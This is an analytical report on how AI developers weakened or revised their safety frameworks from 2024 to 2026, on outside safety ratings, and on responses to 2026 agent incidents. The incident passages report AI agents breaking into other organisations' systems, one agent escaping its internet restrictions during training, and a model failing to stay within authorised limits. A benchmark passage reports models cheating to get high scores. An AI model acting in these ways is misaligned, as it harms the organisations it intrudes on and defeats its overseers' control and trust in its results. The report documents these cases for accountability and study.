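| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 (April 2025) | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
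| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version (February 2026) | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 (July 2026) | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI first to second draft (February 2025) | 42 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI second draft to final (August 2025) | 42 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| xAI August to December 2025 | 43 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | 48 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

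(The rows add up to 307 changes because Zhu's tables differ by one for Google DeepMind's version 3.0.)

Nine of the twelve revisions weakened more commitments than they strengthened. The exceptions were Google DeepMind's version 3.1, Meta's version 2 and xAI's December 2025 revision, which changed only four existing commitments.

The 75 percent figure is a share of the changes, not of all commitments. The earlier versions contained about 536 commitments. Companies left roughly 43 percent unchanged and strengthened 14 percent. They weakened, removed or relocated the other 43 percent.

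The figure also leaves out additions. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 230 of 479 changes, or 48 percent. That would be too generous, because a new commitment may require very little or spell out what an older one already covered. Naver's additions are also overstated, since only a summary of its 2024 framework is public. But leaving additions out is too harsh on a company that drops one promise and makes several useful new ones.

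A bigger problem is that every change counts the same. Microsoft's decision to discuss its framework once a year instead of twice counts as one weakening, and so does Meta's decision to allow the release of high-risk models with safeguards. In the table, Meta's revision has more strengthenings than weakenings, plus 57 additions. But the promise not to release high-risk models was one of the most important in the document, and a reader who cared mainly about it could reasonably conclude that the framework had weakened overall.

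### How reliable the coding is

Zhu coded the documents with help from language models, which also carried out all the reliability checks. No other person coded the documents independently. The models were all versions of Claude, which Anthropic makes, and Anthropic's policy accounts for 117 of the 306 changes. Models from one family could share misreadings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent human coders would be.

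Zhu's finding that most changes were weakenings still holds up fairly well. The share is 67 percent without Anthropic and 70 percent without the mixed changes that his rule counts as weakenings. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of fifty commitments and classed 77 and 78 percent of the changes as weakenings, compared with 85 percent in Zhu's coding of the same sample. The silent revision rate is less certain, because the models' codes often differed from his on whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

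Leaving out the redlined revisions probably didn't exaggerate the result either. Zhu separately traced one of them, Anthropic's revision of version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the company retained 56 commitments, weakened four and added one.

These comparisons don't establish what happened inside the companies. Stelling and colleagues pointed out that xAI had promised to share its test results but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. They added that Grok 4's hacking abilities already exceeded the limits in xAI's draft framework before the final version, published in August, dropped those limits.

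### Vaguer wording at xAI and Google DeepMind

Zhu's counts can't show what the weakened commitments were about. Stelling and colleagues compared the wording of two revisions in detail, xAI's from August 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

xAI's draft had committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. The final version says only that xAI "may" give qualified outside testers and government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. In an emergency, the draft had xAI notifying law enforcement immediately, whereas the final version says that it may notify them.

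Google DeepMind made several of its commitments less specific:

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger threshold for automated AI research | AI progress speeds up substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate | AI progress speeds up substantially compared with historical rates |
| The argument that a model is safe | The company "will" update it | The company "may" update it if necessary |
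| Monitoring after release | A list of the evidence to use, such as attempted misuse | "Post-market monitoring" |
| Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Rivals' models | No provision | The company may consider how much risk its model adds to what rivals' models already pose |

The first change makes it harder to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. An 80 percent speedup in AI progress would fall short of the doubling that the old wording gave as an example. Under the new wording, Google DeepMind could decide either way on whether that speedup crosses the threshold, and outsiders would have no number to check its decision against. Zhu noted that the company described its revised capability levels as "sharpened".

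A shorter text can also be an improvement. A company might name a general governance function because it reorganises often, or drop a list of evidence because new kinds keep appearing. Google DeepMind's next revision, version 3.1, strengthened ten commitments and weakened six, so version 3.0 wasn't the start of a steady decline. Stelling and colleagues objected that neither company had explained its changes well enough for outsiders to tell whether it had learned something or lowered its standards. Zhu's findings aren't entirely independent of theirs, because he used some of their examples to calibrate his coding.

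### Anthropic's promise to pause

The most debated revision is Anthropic's from February 2026. The company's original policy matched each level of AI capability with the safeguards it would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic had already narrowed this promise in October 2024. Version 2.0 allowed the company to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if the required safeguards weren't ready, using temporary measures that the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could approve. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's changelog. Version 2.2 still contained a more limited pause commitment. If a model in training matched the capabilities of one that required stronger security, Anthropic would pause its training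 until that security was in place.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes delay depend on competitors. The new commitments, which appear in an appendix, mostly concern "highly capable" models. For now, that means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
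| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| At least one close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

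Anthropic doesn't list the last situation, but it follows from the conditions on the other three. It is also the situation that worried the company when it rewrote the policy, and probably the most likely one in a competitive industry. The policy does add some discipline. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because other companies' models are already dangerous, it must explain the comparison in a published report. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

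Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't establish that the risk was high either. Second, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, as political priorities shifted towards competitiveness. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

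These reasons rested on the argument that if one developer paused while careless rivals continued, those rivals would set the pace and the one that paused would lose influence. In *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, Duffy and Eadicicco of CNN reported that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company announced the change in the same week that the Pentagon threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless Anthropic loosened its restrictions on military use. Duffy and Eadicicco found no clear link between the two, and Anthropic was still refusing to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

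Critics disputed whether the old promise had depended on what rivals did. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the revision in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that the company had always been able to revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. One reader who commented on the post at LessWrong, an online forum, cited an earlier description of such commitments, in which developers would delay a model if its safeguards weren't ready. The reader thought it would be odd to take this as meaning "unless other groups are not also delaying".

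Karnofsky was right that the policy had an escape clause, since Version 2.2 said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had reached the same level of capability. But the revision changed the default. Under the old text, a company without adequate security had to stop training unless it invoked the exception or publicly revised its policy. Under the new text, it can continue unless one of the conditions for delay applies, so outsiders lose a clear moment at which to object.

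Anthropic's experience also somewhat supports the stepping-stone view. The company says its earlier policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it says it put the stricter safeguards into use in May 2025. Some other companies later adopted similar filters. This is Anthropic's own account, and it might have built the filters anyway. Still, Hale argues that tools of this kind make the next step easier.

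Meeting the stricter standard also became slightly easier just before it took effect. Earlier that May, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered any sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill and access to steal a model. Previously, it had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The company argued that the risks at this level came mainly from large numbers of people misusing a model, not from the few employees able to steal one. That may be true, but with a revision so close to the deadline, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the company made it for that reason or to make the standard easier to meet.

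Version 3.0 also added commitments. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. The company must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, though it describes these as "public goals" rather than "hard commitments". Stelling and colleagues finished their assessment before version 3.0 came out, but they praised the extensive reasoning that accompanied it. Zhu, however, found that the explanation did not identify 58 of the 86 changes under his strict standard. For example, it did not mention that some audit commitments had moved to a separate compliance document.

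Anthropic has since revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times and published redlines of the changes. Version 3.4, published in July 2026, still includes the appendix on competitors.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI had added a competitor-contingent clause ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, covers two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one at the "Critical" level could open up new ones. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It set four conditions:

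- It must rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this.
- It must judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards block only 40. People who want dangerous help can already get it from the rival, so OpenAI might reasonably conclude that blocking only 60 would add little to the overall risk. It could then lower its standard to 60 and still be more protective than the rival. If the rival later dropped to 20, the same reasoning would allow another reduction.

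Under the conditions, OpenAI couldn't relax its safeguards merely because it suspected a rival was planning a careless release, and it couldn't relax them secretly. But it would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions, and the required safeguards could end up only slightly better than the weakest on the market.

Zhu counted the clause as a weakening that OpenAI had properly announced. Other changes in the same revision got less attention. OpenAI's changelog omitted a footnote under which a smaller or modified version of a model below the High level will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The earlier version had also promised a team effort to identify new categories of risk, which Stelling and colleagues singled out as missing from current frameworks. In all, OpenAI weakened, removed or relocated 30 of its 41 earlier commitments and strengthened two.

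OpenAI's clause sets conditions for relaxing a requirement, while Anthropic's new policy requires delay only if certain conditions are met. OpenAI's approach gives outsiders more to hold the company to, because it has to justify departing from the requirement.

Other developers' frameworks also take rivals into account. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk its model would add, and Meta's first framework covered only models that would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. Stelling and colleagues warned that such clauses could lower standards across the industry. The Frontier Model Forum has replied that fixed thresholds could penalise careful developers if less careful ones ignored them. Both points seem right, so such a clause is safer when someone other than the company decides whether it applies.

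### Dilution, learning, or more detail with fewer hard promises

Some of the weakenings look like learning from experience. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of testing every three months, and the company found that this led staff to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months. The longer interval counts as a weakening under Zhu's method, but it may have led to better tests.

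Learning doesn't explain the revisions as a whole very well. A company that had learned that its threshold was in the wrong place would normally choose a better one, but several companies replaced numbers with general language. Google DeepMind dropped its example of a doubling in the speed of AI progress. xAI had required its models to be dishonest less than half the time on a standard test, and in June 2026 it replaced this limit with a general promise to judge whether risks were acceptable. xAI never explained its revisions, so outsiders have no reason to assume that learning prompted them.

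Dilution describes Google DeepMind's version 3.0 and several of xAI's revisions fairly well, but it is too simple a description for Anthropic and Meta, which added many commitments while giving up some of their firmest ones. Anthropic now has to publish much more about the risks of its models than it did in 2023. These disclosures could help outsiders press for stricter rules, and regular public reporting is probably easier to turn into law than an untested promise to pause.

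The four largest developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, nevertheless all loosened their most important promises, giving themselves more freedom to continue after finding that a model was dangerous. The frameworks therefore fit the third pattern best, in which companies give more detail about how they will study and report risks but make fewer firm promises about when they will stop.

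## Outside ratings of AI companies across editions

Companies' published frameworks can't show how thoroughly they test their models or how they treat employees who raise concerns. Outside raters try to assess some of this as well. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, has graded AI companies in its AI Safety Index since late 2024. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored developers of foundation models, which are large models that can be adapted to many uses, in the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. Companies' scores on both indexes rose at first and then fell, though part of that change came from changes in the indexes themselves.

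### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and covers nine companies. Scores use the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4, a C is 2 and an F is 0. No company has scored above a C+ in any edition.

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change since Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
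| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | −0.07 |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | −0.11 |
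| xAI | D− (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | −0.55 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) | – |

The six companies that appear in all four editions averaged 1.25 in 2024, 1.57 and 1.74 in the two editions of 2025, and 1.63 in 2026. As a group, they have kept most of their early gains, but xAI and Z.ai now score lower than they did in 2024.

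For the 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release. They used public documents and a survey of the companies, and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the AI agent incidents of that summer became public. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The experts gave each company one grade per domain and decided how much each indicator should count. Not every expert graded every domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

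This method makes small changes hard to interpret. If one of five experts grading a domain lowers a company from a B to a C, the domain score falls by 0.2 and the overall score by about 0.03. OpenAI's overall score fell by that much between the last two editions, which put it below the 2.3 required for a C+. (One passage of the 2026 report still gives it a C+, but the tables give a C.) It is safest to treat the three leaders as unchanged. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are too large to come from one expert's change of mind.

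Each of the nine companies received its lowest grade, or tied for its lowest, in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The highest grade in this area was a D+. Reviewers found that even the leading three companies had no explicit strategy and scored above the rest mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

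### A better grade despite a weaker promise

The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The four companies made these changes over about a year. OpenAI made its change in April 2025 and Google DeepMind in September 2025, so both were already public when the institute gathered evidence for its Winter 2025 edition, and only Anthropic's and Meta's changes were new.

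Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− between those editions, and Meta's rose from D+ to C−. OpenAI's stayed at C+, and Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C. Reviewers praised Anthropic's framework for its detailed definitions and threat models, and for requiring outside reviews of its risk reports. When an expert gives a single grade for a whole framework, additions like these can raise the grade by more than the loss of a pause commitment lowers it. Anyone who followed only the letter grades would have thought Anthropic's commitments had deepened.

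### What changed between editions of the Safety Index

| | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The average across all rated companies fell from 1.56 in Winter 2025 to 1.27 in Summer 2026, partly because Mistral was added to the list. Without Mistral, the average would have fallen only to 1.39, and xAI and DeepSeek account for about four fifths of that smaller decline.

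The indicators changed less. The institute kept all 35 from Winter 2025 and added two to the current harms domain, on companies' responses to serious incidents and the military use of their models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud all improved in that domain despite the additions. The grading scale was essentially the same, so it doesn't explain the decline either.

The effect of changes in the panel is harder to assess. Six of the seven reviewers in 2026 had also served in Winter 2025. One was new, and two from the earlier panel had left. If the two who left were generous graders, scores would have fallen without any change at the companies. Outsiders can't check this because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

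Reviewers also disagreed about how to grade missing evidence. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. DeepSeek's and Z.ai's governance grades both fell from D to F. Stricter treatment of missing evidence could explain part of that drop.

Changes in method also complicate earlier comparisons. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), the institute's announcement of the Summer 2025 edition, reports that the grades for safety frameworks came from SaferAI, a non-profit that runs its own rating. In 2026 the institute still used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, but its own panel did the grading. The Chinese companies' scores may also have risen in Winter 2025 because that edition included an explanation of Chinese AI regulation. The institute had acknowledged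 in the Summer 2025 announcement that the index rewarded forms of self-governance that are less common in China.

### The institute's own campaigns

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for binding AI regulation, so it is not a neutral observer of voluntary pledges. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI rules in the United States. When it released the Summer 2025 grades, its president, Max Tegmark, said they showed that "self-regulation simply isn't working". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the 2026 panel included several prominent researchers and advocates who are very worried about advanced AI.

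Some of the indicators also reflect the institute's political positions. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute promotes, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Another is the company's position on AI safety laws. If reviewers weighted all ten information-sharing indicators equally, endorsing the statement could add only about 0.07 to a company's overall score. But reviewers choose their own weights, so the actual effect is unknown.

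Mistral objected to the approach for another reason, telling Axios that the index penalised companies that release their model weights, even though their customers can add the safety controls they need. This may be partly right about safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had published no safety framework, since Meta had published one when its main models were still open.

The institute's views probably affect how high the grades are more than how they change between editions, since its aims have stayed much the same. Anyone can check its most damaging finding, on pause pledges, without trusting the panel by comparing the old and new frameworks, as Zhu and Stelling and colleagues did for several of the same companies.

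### The rise and fall of transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, each of which covers a fact a company could disclose, such as how much energy it used to train its main model. A company gets one point for each adequate disclosure, whether the fact is good or bad. In 2024, for example, several companies gained points by clarifying that they had not used human labour to create training data.

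*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 41 in December 2025. The table lists the nine companies scored in both of the last two editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
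| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Average of these nine | – | 55 | 49 |
| Average of all companies in the edition | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Most of the 17-point fall came from a change in which companies were rated. The nine in the table lost only 6 points on average. Five other companies, which had averaged 63 in 2024, dropped out, and the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney) averaged about 22. Large gains at IBM and Writer kept the nine companies' average loss small, but Meta lost about half of its score and Mistral two thirds.

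The first two editions used the same 100 indicators. For the third, the researchers rewrote many of them, required more useful detail, and added subjects such as the cost of building a model and whether its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate it. A company that disclosed as much as before could therefore lose points, as happened when Ranking Digital Rights raised its requirements for internet companies.

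A few cases can be compared regardless of the scoring. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it disclosed none of them. Nobody has calculated what the nine companies would have scored in 2025 under the old indicators, however, so the size of the true decline is unknown. In October 2026, when the 2025 edition was still the latest, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advised caution about the comparison for the same reason.

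The 2024 improvement may reflect companies disclosing information they already had. In 2023, the researchers searched for information themselves, whereas in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports and published the results.

### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI uses companies' published policies to rate how well they identify, measure and reduce risks. It first published ratings in October 2024 and updated them in July 2025. In the second edition, Anthropic scored 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower than in the first edition. SaferAI's founder said that Google did some good safety research but made few firm commitments in its policies.

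SaferAI also calculated that a company that adopted the industry's best practice on every point would score 53 percent, according to figures quoted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*. The leading company could thus have improved a good deal by copying its rivals, but it would still have fallen far short of SaferAI's standard.

SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its six domains, so agreement between the two ratings is weaker confirmation than agreement between two fully independent teams would be.

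### Whether ratings made companies change

The Future of Life Institute says it rates companies to create reputational pressure that offsets the rewards for putting profit before safety. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported that one of the index's creators hoped, when it started, that low scores would motivate companies to improve.

The 2024 transparency reports are the best evidence that outside ratings can lead companies to disclose more. On average, companies published new information on 16.6 indicators, in documents they wrote specifically for the index. They probably would not have released all of it at the same time without being asked. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies set up internal processes to prepare their reports.

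The effect depended on companies' willingness to take part. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM, the centre that runs the index, reports that 74 percent of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024 and only 30 percent in 2025. Two of the nine returning companies, Anthropic and Mistral, stopped preparing their own reports, so the researchers had to collect the information themselves. This probably lowered both companies' scores, since companies that write their own reports tend to score much higher.

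All five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 edition (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid particularly low scores but have little to gain from being highly transparent. If so, ratings may raise the worst companies to an acceptable level without pushing the leaders much further.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index provides weaker evidence. OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind in Summer 2025 partly by publishing its whistleblower policy and answering the institute's survey. But OpenAI had faced public criticism in 2024 over agreements that discouraged former employees from speaking out, so it had other reasons to publish the policy. In Winter 2025, *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that Anthropic had promised to release its own policy, and Anthropic had done so by the next edition. California's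 new AI law, which took effect between those two editions, requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers and may have contributed to the release.

The Winter 2025 edition also made recommendations to each company. If the index strongly influenced companies, they should have followed at least some of the demanding recommendations.

| Recommendation in Winter 2025 | Companies | Position in Summer 2026 |
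|---|---|---|
| Answer the survey | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Only Meta had |
| Publish a full safety framework | Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | None had |
| Make danger thresholds measurable | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | The institute repeated the advice to all three |
| Broaden risk tests and accept more outside oversight | xAI | Reviewers still found "gaping holes" in its tests and no oversight body |

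Companies mostly followed the recommendations that placed little burden on them. Answering a survey takes some staff time, whereas committing to a measurable threshold could one day force a company to delay a model. Similarly, in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, grading raised players' promises more than their contributions.

Tegmark told Axios that the index was already affecting discussions inside companies, and noted that more than half of them now answered its survey. He may know of discussions that outsiders don't, but the response rate is not rising. Five of eight companies answered in Winter 2025 and five of nine in Summer 2026, with Meta joining and xAI dropping out.

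### Better disclosure and better practice

Openness and safety are also hard to separate in the scores of Meta and xAI. Meta, which had just started answering the survey, was the only company whose score rose in 2026, and its information-sharing grade went from D− to D+. xAI stopped answering, and its grade in the same domain fell from C to D. Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators in that domain, and the answers supply evidence for others. But Meta had also published a more detailed framework, and xAI's Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, including minors. DeepSeek had never answered the survey, yet its score fell further than xAI's, so survey responses can't explain all of the changes.

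Sometimes a company looks worse because it is more open. OpenAI was the only company to disclose when outside testing took place relative to its internal use of a model, and it admitted that some of the testing finished only after employees had been using the model widely. Reviewers reasonably criticised this, but they couldn't tell whether the other companies did the same or worse. A rating that penalises honest answers more than silence would discourage companies from answering.

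A company's practice can also be worse than its policy. Reviewers considered parts of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but they lowered its grade because the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They could do this only because the dispute had become public. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify most of what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also can't assess how much they spend protecting model weights.

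Public evidence of harm affects the grades. Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that grades for current harms fell considerably in Winter 2025, largely because of incidents involving ChatGPT. By then, the family of a teenager who had killed himself had sued OpenAI. A company can't avoid such evidence by declining a survey, but the absence of a public scandal doesn't prove its products are safe.

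Testing the models directly avoids some of these problems. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan, a safety start-up, has launched a tracker that compares how models behave on 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often a model cheats to get a high score without completing its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent. Yet two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing. A single grade for Google DeepMind would hide that difference. The tracker has no earlier edition to compare with, and it can't show what a company does with a dangerous model before release. But if Gray Swan repeats the same tests on future models, it could detect improvements in behaviour without relying on what companies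 choose to publish.

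## What companies did after the AI agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several leading developers disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had entered other organisations' computers without permission. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. By 18 September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also reported break-ins, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. By then, all four companies had loosened their most important written safety promises, so their responses help test whether a shock can deepen commitments.

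### How a shock could deepen commitments

Companies learn something about the risk from an accident. Customers, legislators and employees also take notice, so carelessness has worse consequences for a company, as chemical companies found after Bhopal. If an accident affects several rivals at once, each can slow down with less fear that the others will get ahead.

Public attention fades after an incident, but companies have to keep paying for many safeguards. Suppose public pressure makes carelessness cost a company $16 million in the month after an incident, and half as much in each month that follows. A pause that relieves the pressure and costs $5 million a month is worth keeping for two months, because by the third the pressure would cost the company only $4 million. A secure computing cluster that costs $20 million to build and almost nothing to run is also worth having, because the pressure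 would cost about $32 million over time. The cluster will still be there when people have lost interest, but a pause is likely to last only if someone turns it into a rule that the company can't easily drop.

| Response in 2026 | Did an earlier pledge require it? | What did it cost? | Could outsiders check it? | Did it become a standing rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training, August and September | Not clearly | Training time | Hardly | No, OpenAI described it as temporary |
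| Anthropic halts some tests and training environments, August | Not clearly | Several weeks of some research | Hardly | No, the training pause was temporary |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Not clearly | Sales of a nearly finished model | They could see that it wasn't on sale | No, it concerned one model |
| Anthropic embeds outside evaluators, October | Its own promise of September, and in weaker form the White House accord | Staff time and some secrecy | Yes, within limits | Partly, through published levels of access |
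| OpenAI starts embedded assessments, November | Its own promise, and in weaker form the White House accord | Staff time and some secrecy | Yes, within tighter limits | Not yet, these are pilots |
| Anthropic delays its next training run, November | No, by its own account | At least six weeks | Only with inside access | Only if it applies the new standard to later models |

### Pauses without a clear duty to pause

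OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In late September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions during training, OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which left the decision to OpenAI. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training environments for several weeks.

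The closest earlier pledge is the pause commitment from Seoul, but each company decides when it applies, so it is hard to say that it required any of these pauses. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over OpenAI's restructuring, argues that OpenAI had a firmer obligation because state attorneys general had already secured commitments from the company on such safety decisions, including how quickly to resume training after only partly fixing a problem.

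The halt of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a company going further than its written commitments. OpenAI stopped the rollout on 28 September, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. The product was nearly finished, and OpenAI gave up the revenue from releasing it that autumn. The halt came seventeen months after the company added its competitor-contingent clause. OpenAI did not end the product line, since Gray Swan has already tested a GPT-6.2 Astra.

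Neither company's written policy explains these decisions very well. Both had given themselves more room to continue, but both stopped some of their work. This suggests that a company with a weakly worded policy may still act with restraint, but also that outsiders can't use the wording to predict what a company will do next time.

Some employees wanted the industry to go further and signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter can put pressure on their employers, but it doesn't commit them to anything.

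### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay in which he urged the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. He also promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company.

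Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why embedding evaluators would go further than earlier pledges. Outside testers had often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model couldn't have caught it. Much of the risk also depends on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which a tester can't learn from the model alone.

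The companies were less open when they negotiated the details. Both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Anthropic became more flexible, and on 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that the non-profit METR had begun work inside the company.

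OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe narrower terms than METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
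| Team and period | Six people, from October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly the internal systems that Anthropic's own risk assessors use, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and employees whom OpenAI has approved | A handful of models, including at least one internal model, and selected tests of alignment |
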